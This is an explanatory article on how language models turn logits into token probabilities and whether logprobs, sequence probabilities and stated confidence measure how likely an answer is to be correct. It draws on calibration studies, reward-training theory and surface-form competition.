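# Token probabilities of language models and what they say about confidence

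## How a language model turns a probability into a word

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Chatbots and coding agents produce their output by repeating this step, one small piece at a time. Developers can often record the probabilities, and engineers and researchers commonly use them to gauge how sure the model is, accepting an answer when the probability is high and checking it when it is low. Whether this is justified depends on what the numbers are probabilities of, which is easier to understand after seeing how a model produces them.

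### From text to a distribution

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. Tokens do not always match what a reader would think of as a unit. In a sample output from OpenAI's developer guide *Using logprobs* (2023), a blue heart emoji takes up two tokens.

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes how a model turns text into probabilities. Every token in the vocabulary has an ID number. The first layer of the network turns each ID in the input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives similar vectors to tokens found in similar contexts. The next layers, called the transformer, repeatedly revise each vector based on the others. The last layers turn the result into one score for each token in the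 vocabulary.

These scores are the logits. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative, and a higher one means a likelier next token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. (This is the plain setting. Many interfaces let the user first divide all the logits by a number called the temperature, which here is 1.)

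Suppose a toy vocabulary has three tokens with logits 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. Since $e^z$ is never zero, every token in the vocabulary has a positive probability, even one that makes no sense in context.

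### Drawing a token, and running the network again

The network produces a probability distribution over possible next tokens, and a separate procedure, the sampler, picks one. The simplest sampler draws a token at random according to those probabilities, so in the toy case it would draw the first token about 84 times in 100. Another always takes the most probable token. Others discard the unlikely tokens before drawing. Different samplers can run on the same network and produce different text from the same distribution.

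"The model chose this word" describes two steps as one. The network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and then a separate procedure picks one. If that procedure samples at random according to those probabilities, a token with probability 0.04 is picked about one time in 25, without any fault in the network.

Keeling and Street illustrate the rest of the process with the question "Who directed Fight Club?" The network returns a distribution, and the sampler draws "David". The program appends "David" to the question and feeds the longer text back into the network. The network returns a new distribution, and the sampler draws "Fincher". The program can repeat this loop to produce text of any length, and it usually stops when the sampler draws a special token that marks the end.

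### The probability of a whole string

Each of these probabilities is conditional on everything before it. The number attached to "Fincher" is the probability of "Fincher" given the question and given "David". To get the probability of a whole string, one multiplies the conditional probabilities. This is the chain rule, which Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, write as

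$$p(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The product is the sequence probability. Interfaces usually report the natural logarithm of each token probability, the logprob, in place of the probability itself. A logprob of 0 means a probability of 1, and lower probabilities give more negative numbers: 0.95 becomes about −0.05, and 0.01 becomes about −4.6. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, one can add logprobs where one would otherwise multiply probabilities. With invented numbers for a three-token answer:

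| Token | Probability, given all the text before it | Logprob |
|---|---|---|
| David | 0.90 | −0.105 |
| Fincher | 0.98 | −0.020 |
| . (full stop) | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| Whole string | 0.441 | −0.819 |

Multiplying down the middle column gives 0.441. Adding the right-hand column gives −0.819 (after rounding), and $e^{-0.819}$ is also 0.441. The full stop accounts for most of the reduction in the product, although it has no bearing on who directed the film. The model could just as well have continued with "who also directed Seven".

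Logarithms make it easier to compute the probability of a long string of words. In Keeling and Street's example, 50 words with a probability of 0.8 each have a combined probability of about 0.000014. Several thousand such words would have a combined probability so small that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, but the sum of their logprobs would still be a manageable number.

The probability of a sequence shrinks quickly even when every token in it is likely. The blue heart output in OpenAI's guide is 14 tokens long. Nine had probabilities above 99%, and the least likely, a colon followed by a line break, had 89.3%. The whole output had a probability of 72.19%.

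### What training rewards

Training determines these numbers. Developers run the network over a very large body of text and, at each position, compare its distribution with the token that came next. The penalty, called the cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to that token, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average penalty. Suppose that some stretch of text occurs 100 times in the training data, followed 70 times by token A and 30 times by token B. A network that gives A a probability of 0.99 gets a very small penalty in the 70 cases but a large one in the other 30, for an average of 1.39. At 0.5 the average is 0.69. The minimum, 0.61, falls at exactly 0.7, the frequency of A in the text. More generally, Wagner and Abend state that a model that fitted its data ideally under this loss would recover the distribution that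 generated the data. Real networks only approximate that distribution, and because most stretches of text have no exact repetitions in the training data, they have to generalise from similar ones.

A model with only this training is a base model. Given a question, it may well continue with four more questions, since lists of questions are common in text. Post-training turns it into an assistant or agent. Wagner and Abend describe two common steps. In the first, developers continue with the same cross-entropy loss but on examples of instructions followed by helpful responses. In the second, they train the model to produce responses that score highly on a reward, often one learned from human preferences. Unlike cross-entropy, the reward taken alone is optimized when the model puts all its probability on the single best-scoring response. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far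 from the earlier distribution. A post-trained model still outputs a softmax distribution over tokens, but frequency in a body of text is no longer the only thing that shaped it.

### Entropy and calibration

Two measures come up whenever people discuss these numbers as confidence. Entropy captures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The toy distribution of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 has an entropy of 0.52. The entropy would be 0 if one token had all the probability, and 1.10, the maximum for three options, if each token had a third. Calculating entropy requires the full distribution but not knowledge of whether any of the tokens leads to a true statement.

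Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the claims they are attached to are true. In Keeling and Street's example, 80% of the propositions given a probability of 80% are true. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, and some method assigns a probability of 70% to 100 of the answers and 90% to the rest. If 70 of the first hundred are right, the method is calibrated at 70%. If only 72 of the second hundred are right, it is overconfident at 90% by 18 percentage points. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so one wrong answer at 90% doesn't show that the method is miscalibrated. A calibrated method should get about one in ten such answers wrong.

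The definition also does not specify which probability to check. It could be the probability of the first token, the probability of the whole string, or a percentage that the model writes when asked. These can differ greatly for the same answer.

### Who can still see the numbers

By late 2026 several of the largest developers had stopped returning logprobs for many of their newer models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which covers models up to GPT-6.1, lists logprobs as unsupported unless the developer sets "reasoning effort" to "none", which makes the model answer without working through the problem first. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Requests can also fail on models that do return logprobs. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers received logprobs from GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4, but requests for two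 or more alternatives per position often ended in a server error.

*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the example. A developer later asked on Google's forum why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*), and was told that this was intended and that the 3.X models no longer provide them. xAI's *Chat Completions* lists the feature as unsupported from grok-4.20 onwards. Requests for logprobs from those models return neither logprobs nor an error. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes the same behavior in the layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude, where the request field is ignored and the response field is always empty.

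The Chinese company DeepSeek is an exception. Its *Chat Completions API* documents logprobs for both the answer and the reasoning that precedes it, with up to 20 alternatives at each position. A token outside the top 20 gets a placeholder of −9999.0, which makes any sum that includes it useless. Anyone with the hardware can also run an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to download, and read the entire distribution. A researcher studying token probabilities today will therefore mostly work with open-weight models, older closed ones, or newer ones with their reasoning switched off.

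### A wrong date at high probability

Suppose someone asks a model when a minor composer died, and it writes "14 March 1872". The date takes four tokens, "14", "March", "187" and "2", with probabilities of 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.96. The sequence probability, which is the product of these, is 0.90, even though the composer died in 1874.

The example is invented, but models do make errors of this kind. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues took trivia questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, put innocuous text before each one, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the cases in which the model now answered wrongly. With Mistral-7B, a small base model, about 20% of these wrong answers began with a token whose probability was above 0.5. With the post-trained version, about 20% began with a token at 0.9 or higher. The models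 date from 2024 and the prompts were chosen because they cause errors, so the percentages do not show how often a current assistant makes such errors. They also depend only on the first token of each answer, though Simhi and colleagues also found high-certainty errors with a measure that samples whole answers and groups them by meaning. Right answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones. However, the models had repeatedly answered the same questions correctly under other wording, so lack of knowledge does not explain the high probabilities of the wrong answers.

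The companies' own guides describe the numbers as confidence. Dong tells developers that a logprob closer to 0 "indicates higher model confidence in its choice". OpenAI's guide does much the same, but one of its own examples shows the difficulty. A model had to judge whether an article about the mathematician Ada Lovelace contained enough information to answer certain questions fully. It returned "True" with a probability of 99.59% for a question that the guide lists as "only partially covered". OpenAI comments that such confidence measures certainty in the classification and does not show that the classification is correct.

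The model assigned a probability of 0.96 to the last digit of the composer's death year, and its training rewarded good probabilities, but the year is wrong. Either the model was sure of something false, or the 0.96 was not the probability that the composer died in 1872.

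## What the number is a probability of

The 0.96 on the last digit of the composer's death year was the probability of a token, given the question and the digits before it. Reading it as the probability that the composer died in 1872 assumes that the model's probability of producing a statement equals the probability that the statement is true. Wagner and Abend argue that the two generally don't match, because a model's output distribution can represent any of three things.

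A language model's token probabilities can represent how often a text continues in each possible way (source distribution estimation). They can also represent how likely the events in the text are (target distribution estimation), or be used to pick the best single answer (response prediction). The rest of this section uses plainer names for these: text frequency, event probability and best response.

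### One coin, three correct answers

Wagner and Abend's example is a biased coin that lands heads more often than tails. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time.

A base model given "I tossed the coin and it landed on" should assign each next word a probability equal to its frequency in similar text. Writers may well mention heads more often than coins land on it. If "heads" follows in 75% of such passages (an invented figure), then 0.75 is the correct output. Wagner and Abend cite a 2025 finding by Gupta and colleagues that models favor heads even when the prompt describes the coin as fair. Similarly, models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

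The event probability is 0.60. A model that reproduces text frequencies would output 0.60 only if its training text reported tosses accurately and heads and tails were equally likely to be recorded when they occurred.

For the best response, someone has to guess the next toss and gets a point for guessing right. If they guess heads with probability $q$, their chance of being right is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

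Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most accurate strategy is to guess heads every time, which is right 60% of the time. Guessing heads at random on 60% of flips is right only 52% of the time. A model that guesses as accurately as possible therefore gives "heads" a probability of 1, even though the coin's chance of landing heads is 0.6.

The three correct outputs are therefore 0.75, 0.60 and 1.00, even though the coin and the knowledge of it are the same. Much of the difference comes from the scoring rule. A model trained on accurate reports of the tosses does best with 0.60 under cross-entropy loss, but with 1.00 under a score that counts only right and wrong guesses. Someone who read the 1.00 as confidence would wrongly conclude that the coin cannot land tails.

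Changing the prompt can be enough to change the target. After "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match how often it follows those words in text. But if the prompt quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to follow, the best answer is "are" every time, even if "are" follows in only 70% of texts. Wagner and Abend criticize earlier work by Hu and Levy for expecting the same probabilities from both prompts. They make a similar point about two models that are asked for a birthday. One answers with only a date, and the other gives the same date but adds that it isn't sure. Both should produce that date every time if they have no better candidate, so its probability can't be used to tell which model has more reason for doubt.

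### What each stage of training favors

Pretraining favors text frequency, since the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text.

A token's probability is sometimes also the probability of the event it describes. Suppose the training text contains many multiple-choice questions, each followed by the correct letter, and the network cannot tell some of these questions apart. If B is correct for 70% of that group, the loss is lowest when the network gives B a probability of 0.7, which is also the chance that B is right. This is a good reason to expect some calibration from a base model on exam questions (a later section covers the measurements). Wagner and Abend call it a "category error" to expect generation probabilities to match the chance of being correct. That seems fair for a model trained to give best responses, but too strong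 for a base model completing an answer key.

In the first step of post-training, the model learns from example responses whose writers had already decided what to answer. If a hundred sensible writers know that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and each has to guess a toss, they all write "heads". A model that fits their answers gives "heads" a probability of 1. The model has still learned a frequency, but of people's best guesses. In practice the writers disagree more than this, so the model gives other answers some probability.

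Training on a reward directly favors the best response. Developers don't usually run any of these training stages with the event's probability as a goal in itself.

### How reward training sharpens a guess

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that training on reward alone would collapse the model onto its best-scoring output even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, developers instead maximize

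$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability for answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ is the new probability, and $R(y)$ is the expected (average) reward for that answer. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the new distribution moves away from the old one. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for moving away.

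The derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) takes only a few lines. One differentiates with respect to each $\pi(y)$, with the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, and sets the result to zero. This gives

$$\ln \pi(y) = \ln \pi_0(y) + \frac{R(y)}{\beta} + \text{constant}$$

or, equivalently,

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

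An answer's probability after training is ideally proportional to its probability before training times $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is the answer's expected reward. If each answer is a single token, training ideally adds $R/\beta$ to that token's logit.

Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.6 on heads and 0.4 on tails, and gets a reward of 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. The expected rewards for guessing heads and tails are also 0.6 and 0.4.

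| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Expected reward | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| $e^{R/\beta}$ at $\beta$ = 0.1 | 403.4 | 54.6 |
| Old probability × $e^{R/\beta}$ | 242.1 | 21.8 |
| New probability at $\beta$ = 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| New probability at $\beta$ = 0.02 | 0.99997 | 0.00003 |

We can check the result at $\beta$ = 0.1 by computing the objective. Staying at 0.6 scores 0.520, always answering "heads" scores 0.549, and the optimum at 0.92 scores 0.558.

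The rewards raised the model's probability of "heads" to 0.92, though the coin still lands heads 60% of the time. The model learned nothing new about the coin, because the rewards reflected the same 60/40 split that the model started with. Whether the probability stops at 0.92 or rises to 0.99997 depends on a setting that a developer chose.

The same thing can happen with facts. Suppose a model's first guess is right on 60% of a thousand questions about minor composers, its second guess is right on the other 40%, and nothing in the network distinguishes the two groups. Training then adjusts the model's guesses on every question according to the average rewards, and the probability of the first guess moves towards 100%. The formula describes an ideal end point that real training doesn't reach, and a real network may also learn some of the answers during training.

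Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. This evidence is about which outputs earn reward and has no bearing on how the coin will land, so their reading doesn't show that the result is a rational degree of belief about the coin.

If a question has several right answers, the probability of an answer can also be far too low as a measure of its correctness. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies rewards of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the starting model with its wrong answers removed. In the paper's toy example, three right answers start at 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong ones start at 0.25 each. The right answers end up at 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Someone who sees 0.20 on the first answer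 might think it is probably wrong, although it is right.

That is the ideal case. Without any penalty, a model that always produces one right answer scores the same as a model that spreads its probability over all the right answers. Dymetman notes that some recent training recipes drop the penalty. He also argues that real networks, which cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly, tend to collapse onto a few right answers when $\beta$ is small. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes more of the collapse to the objective, because its optimum tends to be concentrated under common settings such as a weak penalty.

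### Asking models for a coin toss

If post-training pushes models towards best responses, they should be bad at producing random outcomes, even where they know the odds. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat on ten prompts, such as flipping a coin, rolling a die and picking a Shakespeare play. Each prompt had a plain version and a version that asked for randomness, with words like "fair" or "uniformly at random". All of them told the model to give only the result. The researchers drew five samples per version and averaged the probabilities of the answers that came out. Four of the ten prompts show the pattern:

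| Prompt | Uniform probability | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, random | DeepSeek, plain | DeepSeek, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.999 | 1.0 | 0.998 |
| Roll a die | 0.167 | 0.96 | 0.924 | 0.3 | 0.593 |
| Pick a card | 0.019 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.6 | 0.994 |
| Pick a Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.66 | 0.2 | 0.979 | 0.4 |

Both models answered "heads" in all ten coin tosses and "4" in all ten die rolls. Asking for randomness often helped GPT-4.1, but it made DeepSeek draw the seven of hearts almost every time. Every answer was possible in its scenario, although DeepSeek's answers were sometimes incomplete, such as a roulette pocket without its color. In follow-up chats, both models described the correct distributions.

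Five samples per prompt is very few, and DeepSeek's die results look odd. It answered 4 in all ten rolls, which would happen less than once in a thousand tries at the reported average probabilities of 0.3 and 0.593, so the answers may not have been sampled from those probabilities. The plain prompts are also a doubtful test, because someone asked to pick a Shakespeare play may reasonably pick *Hamlet* every time. The "uniformly at random" versions are better evidence because they clearly rule out favoring one answer.

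Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, ran a much larger test, in which the prompt itself contains the odds. In a typical prompt, Billy blindly grabs a marble from a bag of 17 red and 99 blue ones, and the model has to supply the color. They used about 165,000 marble problems, 33,600 word problems of the same form (such as which tree lightning struck) and 4,500 problems that asked for a number drawn uniformly from a range. They tested twelve models, eight of them in both base and instruction-tuned versions, and added up the probabilities of a word's variants, such as "red" and "Red". In one case with 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%, when the actual chance of drawing red was 50.2%.

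Lovering and colleagues scored each model by the distance between its probabilities and the correct ones, so 0 is perfect. A rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous option scored 0.15 on the marbles and 0.17 on the word problems. On the marbles, GPT-3.5 scored 0.30, the best of the instruction-tuned models, and the others scored between 0.40 and 0.55. On the word problems, no model did better than a rule that puts all the probability on the more numerous option.

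Instruction tuning made the models much more likely to name one of the available options, but it also cut the entropy of their answers to, on average, about half that of the correct probabilities. This is what we would expect if tuning shifted the models towards giving the best response. In an extreme case, GPT-4o put 99.7% on red, which is the better guess by only one marble.

Some of the other errors don't fit any of the three targets. With purple listed first and white second, GPT-4o-mini put most of its probability on purple in all 100 combinations of numbers, even when white marbles were more common. With white listed first, it tended to pick the more numerous color. Other models favored either the first or the second option. A model that picks purple because it is listed first is a bad predictor as well as a bad source of probabilities, so a change of target can't explain all the miscalibration.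 Lovering and colleagues had also prompted the instruction-tuned models to match their outputs to the numbers, so the models failed at the task even if a change of target explains why.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Many newer ones don't return logprobs, so repeating the tests on them would usually mean sampling many answers and counting how often each one appears.

### Wording, chance and missing knowledge

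When a model does spread its probability over several tokens, there can be quite different reasons for it. Imagine three prompts, each of which leaves a model with two candidates at 0.5:

- Asked who directed *Fight Club*, it may begin with "David" or with "The", as in "The director was David Fincher".
- Asked to complete a report of a fair coin toss, it may write "heads" or "tails".
- Asked when the minor composer died, it may write "1872" or "1874".

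The entropy is 0.69 in all three cases. In the first, the spread comes from wording, and the model may put nearly all its probability on one director (the next section covers how to add up the probabilities of different wordings). In the second, the spread comes from chance in the world, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. More knowledge would not help the model predict a fair coin flip. In the third, the spread comes from missing knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, which a good reference book would remove.

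Token probabilities alone are not enough to distinguish these cases. One has to run a further test, such as grouping the answers by meaning or giving the model a relevant document, and see how the spread changes. A lack of spread is no easier to interpret, because reward training can remove the spread without making the coin less random or the composer less obscure.

Chance and missing knowledge can also look alike to a predictor that makes no mistakes. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, imagines a process that writes 0s and 1s in one of two modes. In the first mode the digits strictly alternate, and in the second each digit is a fair coin toss. The predictor sees the digits but not the mode. If the digits so far happen to alternate, and the predictor gives the alternating mode a probability of 0.9, it should give the next alternation a probability of

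$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$$

If the process is in coin-toss mode, the digits have a 0.5 chance of alternating. Corielli describes the predictor as overconfident in this case, which is true relative to the hidden mode, but the predictor isn't miscalibrated. Across all the occasions when it has this evidence and assigns 0.95 to alternation, the digits alternate 95% of the time, because the process is usually in the alternating mode.

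Corielli then adds an outside source that reports the mode correctly with probability $\gamma$. If it reports "coin toss", that mode should become the more likely one only if $\gamma$ is above 0.9, the weight the predictor had given to the other mode. At $\gamma$ = 0.95, the probability of an alternation falls from 0.95 to about 0.66. Raising the sampling temperature would also spread out the predictions, but equally in both modes and without adding information about which one is active.

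### Writing the probability down

Wagner and Abend propose that a model should state the probability in its answer. Someone who wants to know about the coin should ask for the chance of heads and get "60%" in reply. They call this second-order prediction, and *Express Your Doubts*, the version of their paper listed for ICML 2026, calls it "the only theoretically sound method".

The argument for it is that the pull towards a single best answer now does no harm. When the question is about the next toss, the best answer is "heads" and the 60% disappears. When the question is about the chance of heads, the best answer is "60%". Developers can reward this directly. Suppose they penalize a stated probability $s$ by the square of its distance from the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. The expected penalty is

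$$0.6(1-s)^2 + 0.4s^2$$

The expected penalty is lowest at $s = 0.6$, where it equals 0.24. Stating 100% raises it to 0.40. A model that has learned to minimize this penalty might write "60" with a token probability of 0.99. The two numbers don't contradict each other, because 0.99 is the probability of writing "60", while the 60% is about the coin. *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning along these lines to train models to attach a confidence score to each sentence of a long answer.

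A confidence number that a model states is itself sampled text. It comes from the same network and sampler as every other token, so another run may produce a different number. The chances a model states for heads and tails need not add up to 100%. A model may also say "90%" because it learned from its training text that people who answer questions tend to sound about that sure. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports evidence for this kind of imitation.

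*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model's stated confidence is more than imitation. The researchers mainly used Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, and had it rate its confidence in short answers to trivia questions. When they copied the network's internal vectors at the line break just after the answer from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. So the network had already computed something like an assessment of the answer by the line break, and the stated rating depended partly on it. The internal vectors also explained a substantial part of the variation in stated confidence that the token probabilities did not. The ratings were only a moderately good guide to whether an answer was right. Given one right and one wrong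 answer picked at random, the model rated the right one higher about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

An internal assessment can still be wrong, and stated confidence often is. In the audit *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by the token probabilities. Some replies contained no usable number. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that stated confidence also depends on how one asks for it, though less so in larger models. However, Wagner and Abend cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which stated probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities. Wagner and Abend concede that current models often state probabilities badly, but attribute this to the models' knowledge and reasoning, which better training can improve. They argue that the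 problem with token probabilities is the objective itself, which is wrong for expressing confidence.

That seems right about the objective, but it isn't a reason to trust a particular "90%" from a particular model. One has to check these numbers against outcomes, just as with token probabilities.

Even a well-calibrated stated probability doesn't show whether the doubt comes from chance or from missing knowledge. A model should state a 50% chance of heads for a coin it knows to be fair, and also for a coin whose bias could be anything. Asking what it would state after seeing ten heads in a row can distinguish the two cases. It should still state 50% for the fair coin, but 11/12, or about 92%, for the unknown coin if every bias was equally likely at the start.

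## From the probability of a string to the probability of an answer

When a model writes "60%", the number applies to the answer however the model words it. Token probabilities belong to particular strings, and most answers can take the form of many different strings. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to its complete replies when someone asks for the capital of France:

| Complete reply | Probability |
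|---|---|
| Paris | 0.45 |
| It's Paris | 0.25 |
| The capital is Paris | 0.20 |
| Lyon | 0.05 |
| The capital is Lyon | 0.05 |

The numbers are invented, but the example follows one in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). The most likely string has a probability of 0.45, so the model looks more likely to be wrong than right. But three of the strings give the same answer, and their probabilities add up to 0.90.

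All the strings that express one answer form an answer class. The probability of the class $c$, given the question $x$, is the sum of the sequence probabilities of its members:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x)$$

The most probable string can express a less probable answer. Suppose a model is asked what year a minor composer died, and it gives "1872" a probability of 0.30, "1874" 0.25, "In 1874" 0.25 and "He died in 1874" 0.20. A program that picks the most probable string will report 1872, although the model answers 1874 in 70% of samples.

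The sum is correct only if each string is complete, including the marker that ends the reply. Without that marker, the probability of "Paris" includes the probability of every longer reply that starts with that word, such as "Paris, France", so adding the two would count the longer reply twice.

### Surface form competition

A common way to test early language models on multiple-choice questions was to compute the probability of each option after the question and take the most probable one as the model's answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that the options also compete for probability with strings that aren't on the list. In one example, the question is what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub",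 which is a good answer but not an option, and leave less for "whirlpool bath" than for "puddle". In another example, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but gave "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada".

Their correction divides an option's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral text from the same kind of task:

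$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{neutral}})}$$

For a question that begins "The bar closed because", the neutral text is just "because". Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.001 after the question about water and 0.00001 after the neutral text, while "puddle" has 0.004 and 0.0004. After the question, "puddle" is four times as likely as "whirlpool bath". But "whirlpool bath" is 100 times more likely after the question than after the neutral text, and "puddle" only 10 times, so their scores are 100 and 10. These scores can rank options, but they aren't probabilities.

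Holtzman and colleagues tested this correction on eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3 with 16 test sets. Depending on the model, it gave the best or joint best accuracy on 63% to 87% of the sets. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, the source of the bath question, but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.5% on HellaSwag, where the model has to choose how a passage continues.

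To check that competition was the cause, they reversed a set of cause-and-effect questions, putting the options first so that the model scored the same closing words each time. This removed the competition between different wordings of an answer. In the original order, changing the reason the bar closed from "it was 3 AM" to "it was 3:30AM" lowered the logprob from about −16 to −20, a 55-fold drop in probability. In the reversed order, the closing words had a logprob of about −12 with either reason.

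Holtzman and colleagues concluded that competition was the main reason raw probabilities did worse, but their accuracy figures support this less well than the example does. Averaged over the eight models, raw probabilities got 71.9% of the original questions right. Reversing the questions to remove the competition raised this to 72.7%, while applying the correction to the original questions raised it to 74.8%. The researchers suggest that the reversed questions read less naturally, which may have lowered the scores, but the correction may also have helped for reasons other than competition.

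*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) derives a limit on how much competition from synonyms can affect the model's choice. Synonyms can't take more probability than the listed options leave over. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left. Even if all of that were on synonyms of "puddle", adding it to "puddle" would give only 0.45, which is still less than 0.55. In general, competition cannot change the model's choice if the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options.

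Showing the options in the prompt can reduce the probability that falls outside them. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this with six models and three sets of questions. When the prompt labeled each option with a letter and included one worked example, those letters received nearly 100% of the probability in every model. Accuracy did not always rise with the probability on the options. Two base models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, were most accurate when the prompt contained only the question, even though the options then received the least probability. For FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, both post-trained, accuracy and probability on the options rose together.

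In a further test on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, showing the model the options without any question raised their total probability from about 0 to 67% on average. Adding the question raised the total by only 3 more points but accuracy by 12. The total mostly reflects whether the model has picked up the format, while accuracy depends on how it divides that total among the options. A model can therefore raise the total by learning the format without answering more questions correctly.

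The correction helped when the prompt didn't list the options, but it generally made the two strongest models less accurate. Wiegreffe and colleagues also noticed that it introduces a new kind of competition. An option that is the right answer to many questions has a high probability to begin with, and dividing by that probability penalizes it. All these models are old, and a current assistant taking a multiple-choice test can be shown the options and asked to reply with a letter. The original problem remains when a model answers in its own words.

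### Pooling the tokens of one reply

Developers often have just one reply and its logprobs, and want a single number from them. There are four common ways to get one:

- The product of the token probabilities, which is the sequence probability.
- The geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product for a reply of $n$ tokens. Averaging the logprobs and raising $e$ to the result gives the same number.
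- The minimum, or the probability of the least likely token.
- The probability of the first answer token, meaning the first token that carries the content of the answer. Here that is "Paris" or "Lyon".

The table applies them to the five replies about France. It treats "It's" as one token and rounds probabilities very close to 1, including the end marker's, up to 1.

| Reply | Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum | First answer token |
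|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| It's Paris | 0.25, 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| The capital is Paris | 0.25, 1.00, 1.00, 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Lyon | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The capital is Lyon | 0.25, 1.00, 1.00, 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The same model gives the same correct answer in the first three rows, but the pooled number ranges from 0.20 to 1.00. None of the entries is 0.90, the probability that the model answers Paris.

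The geometric mean also gives "The capital is Lyon" a higher score (0.47) than "Paris" (0.45). The words "capital" and "is" are almost certain once the model has written "The", so they raise the average even though they don't indicate which city is the capital. Padding "The capital is Paris" with six more tokens with probabilities near 1 would leave the product at 0.20 but raise the geometric mean from 0.67 to 0.85. If the six tokens had a probability of 0.8 each, the product would fall to 0.05, but the geometric mean would still rise to 0.74.

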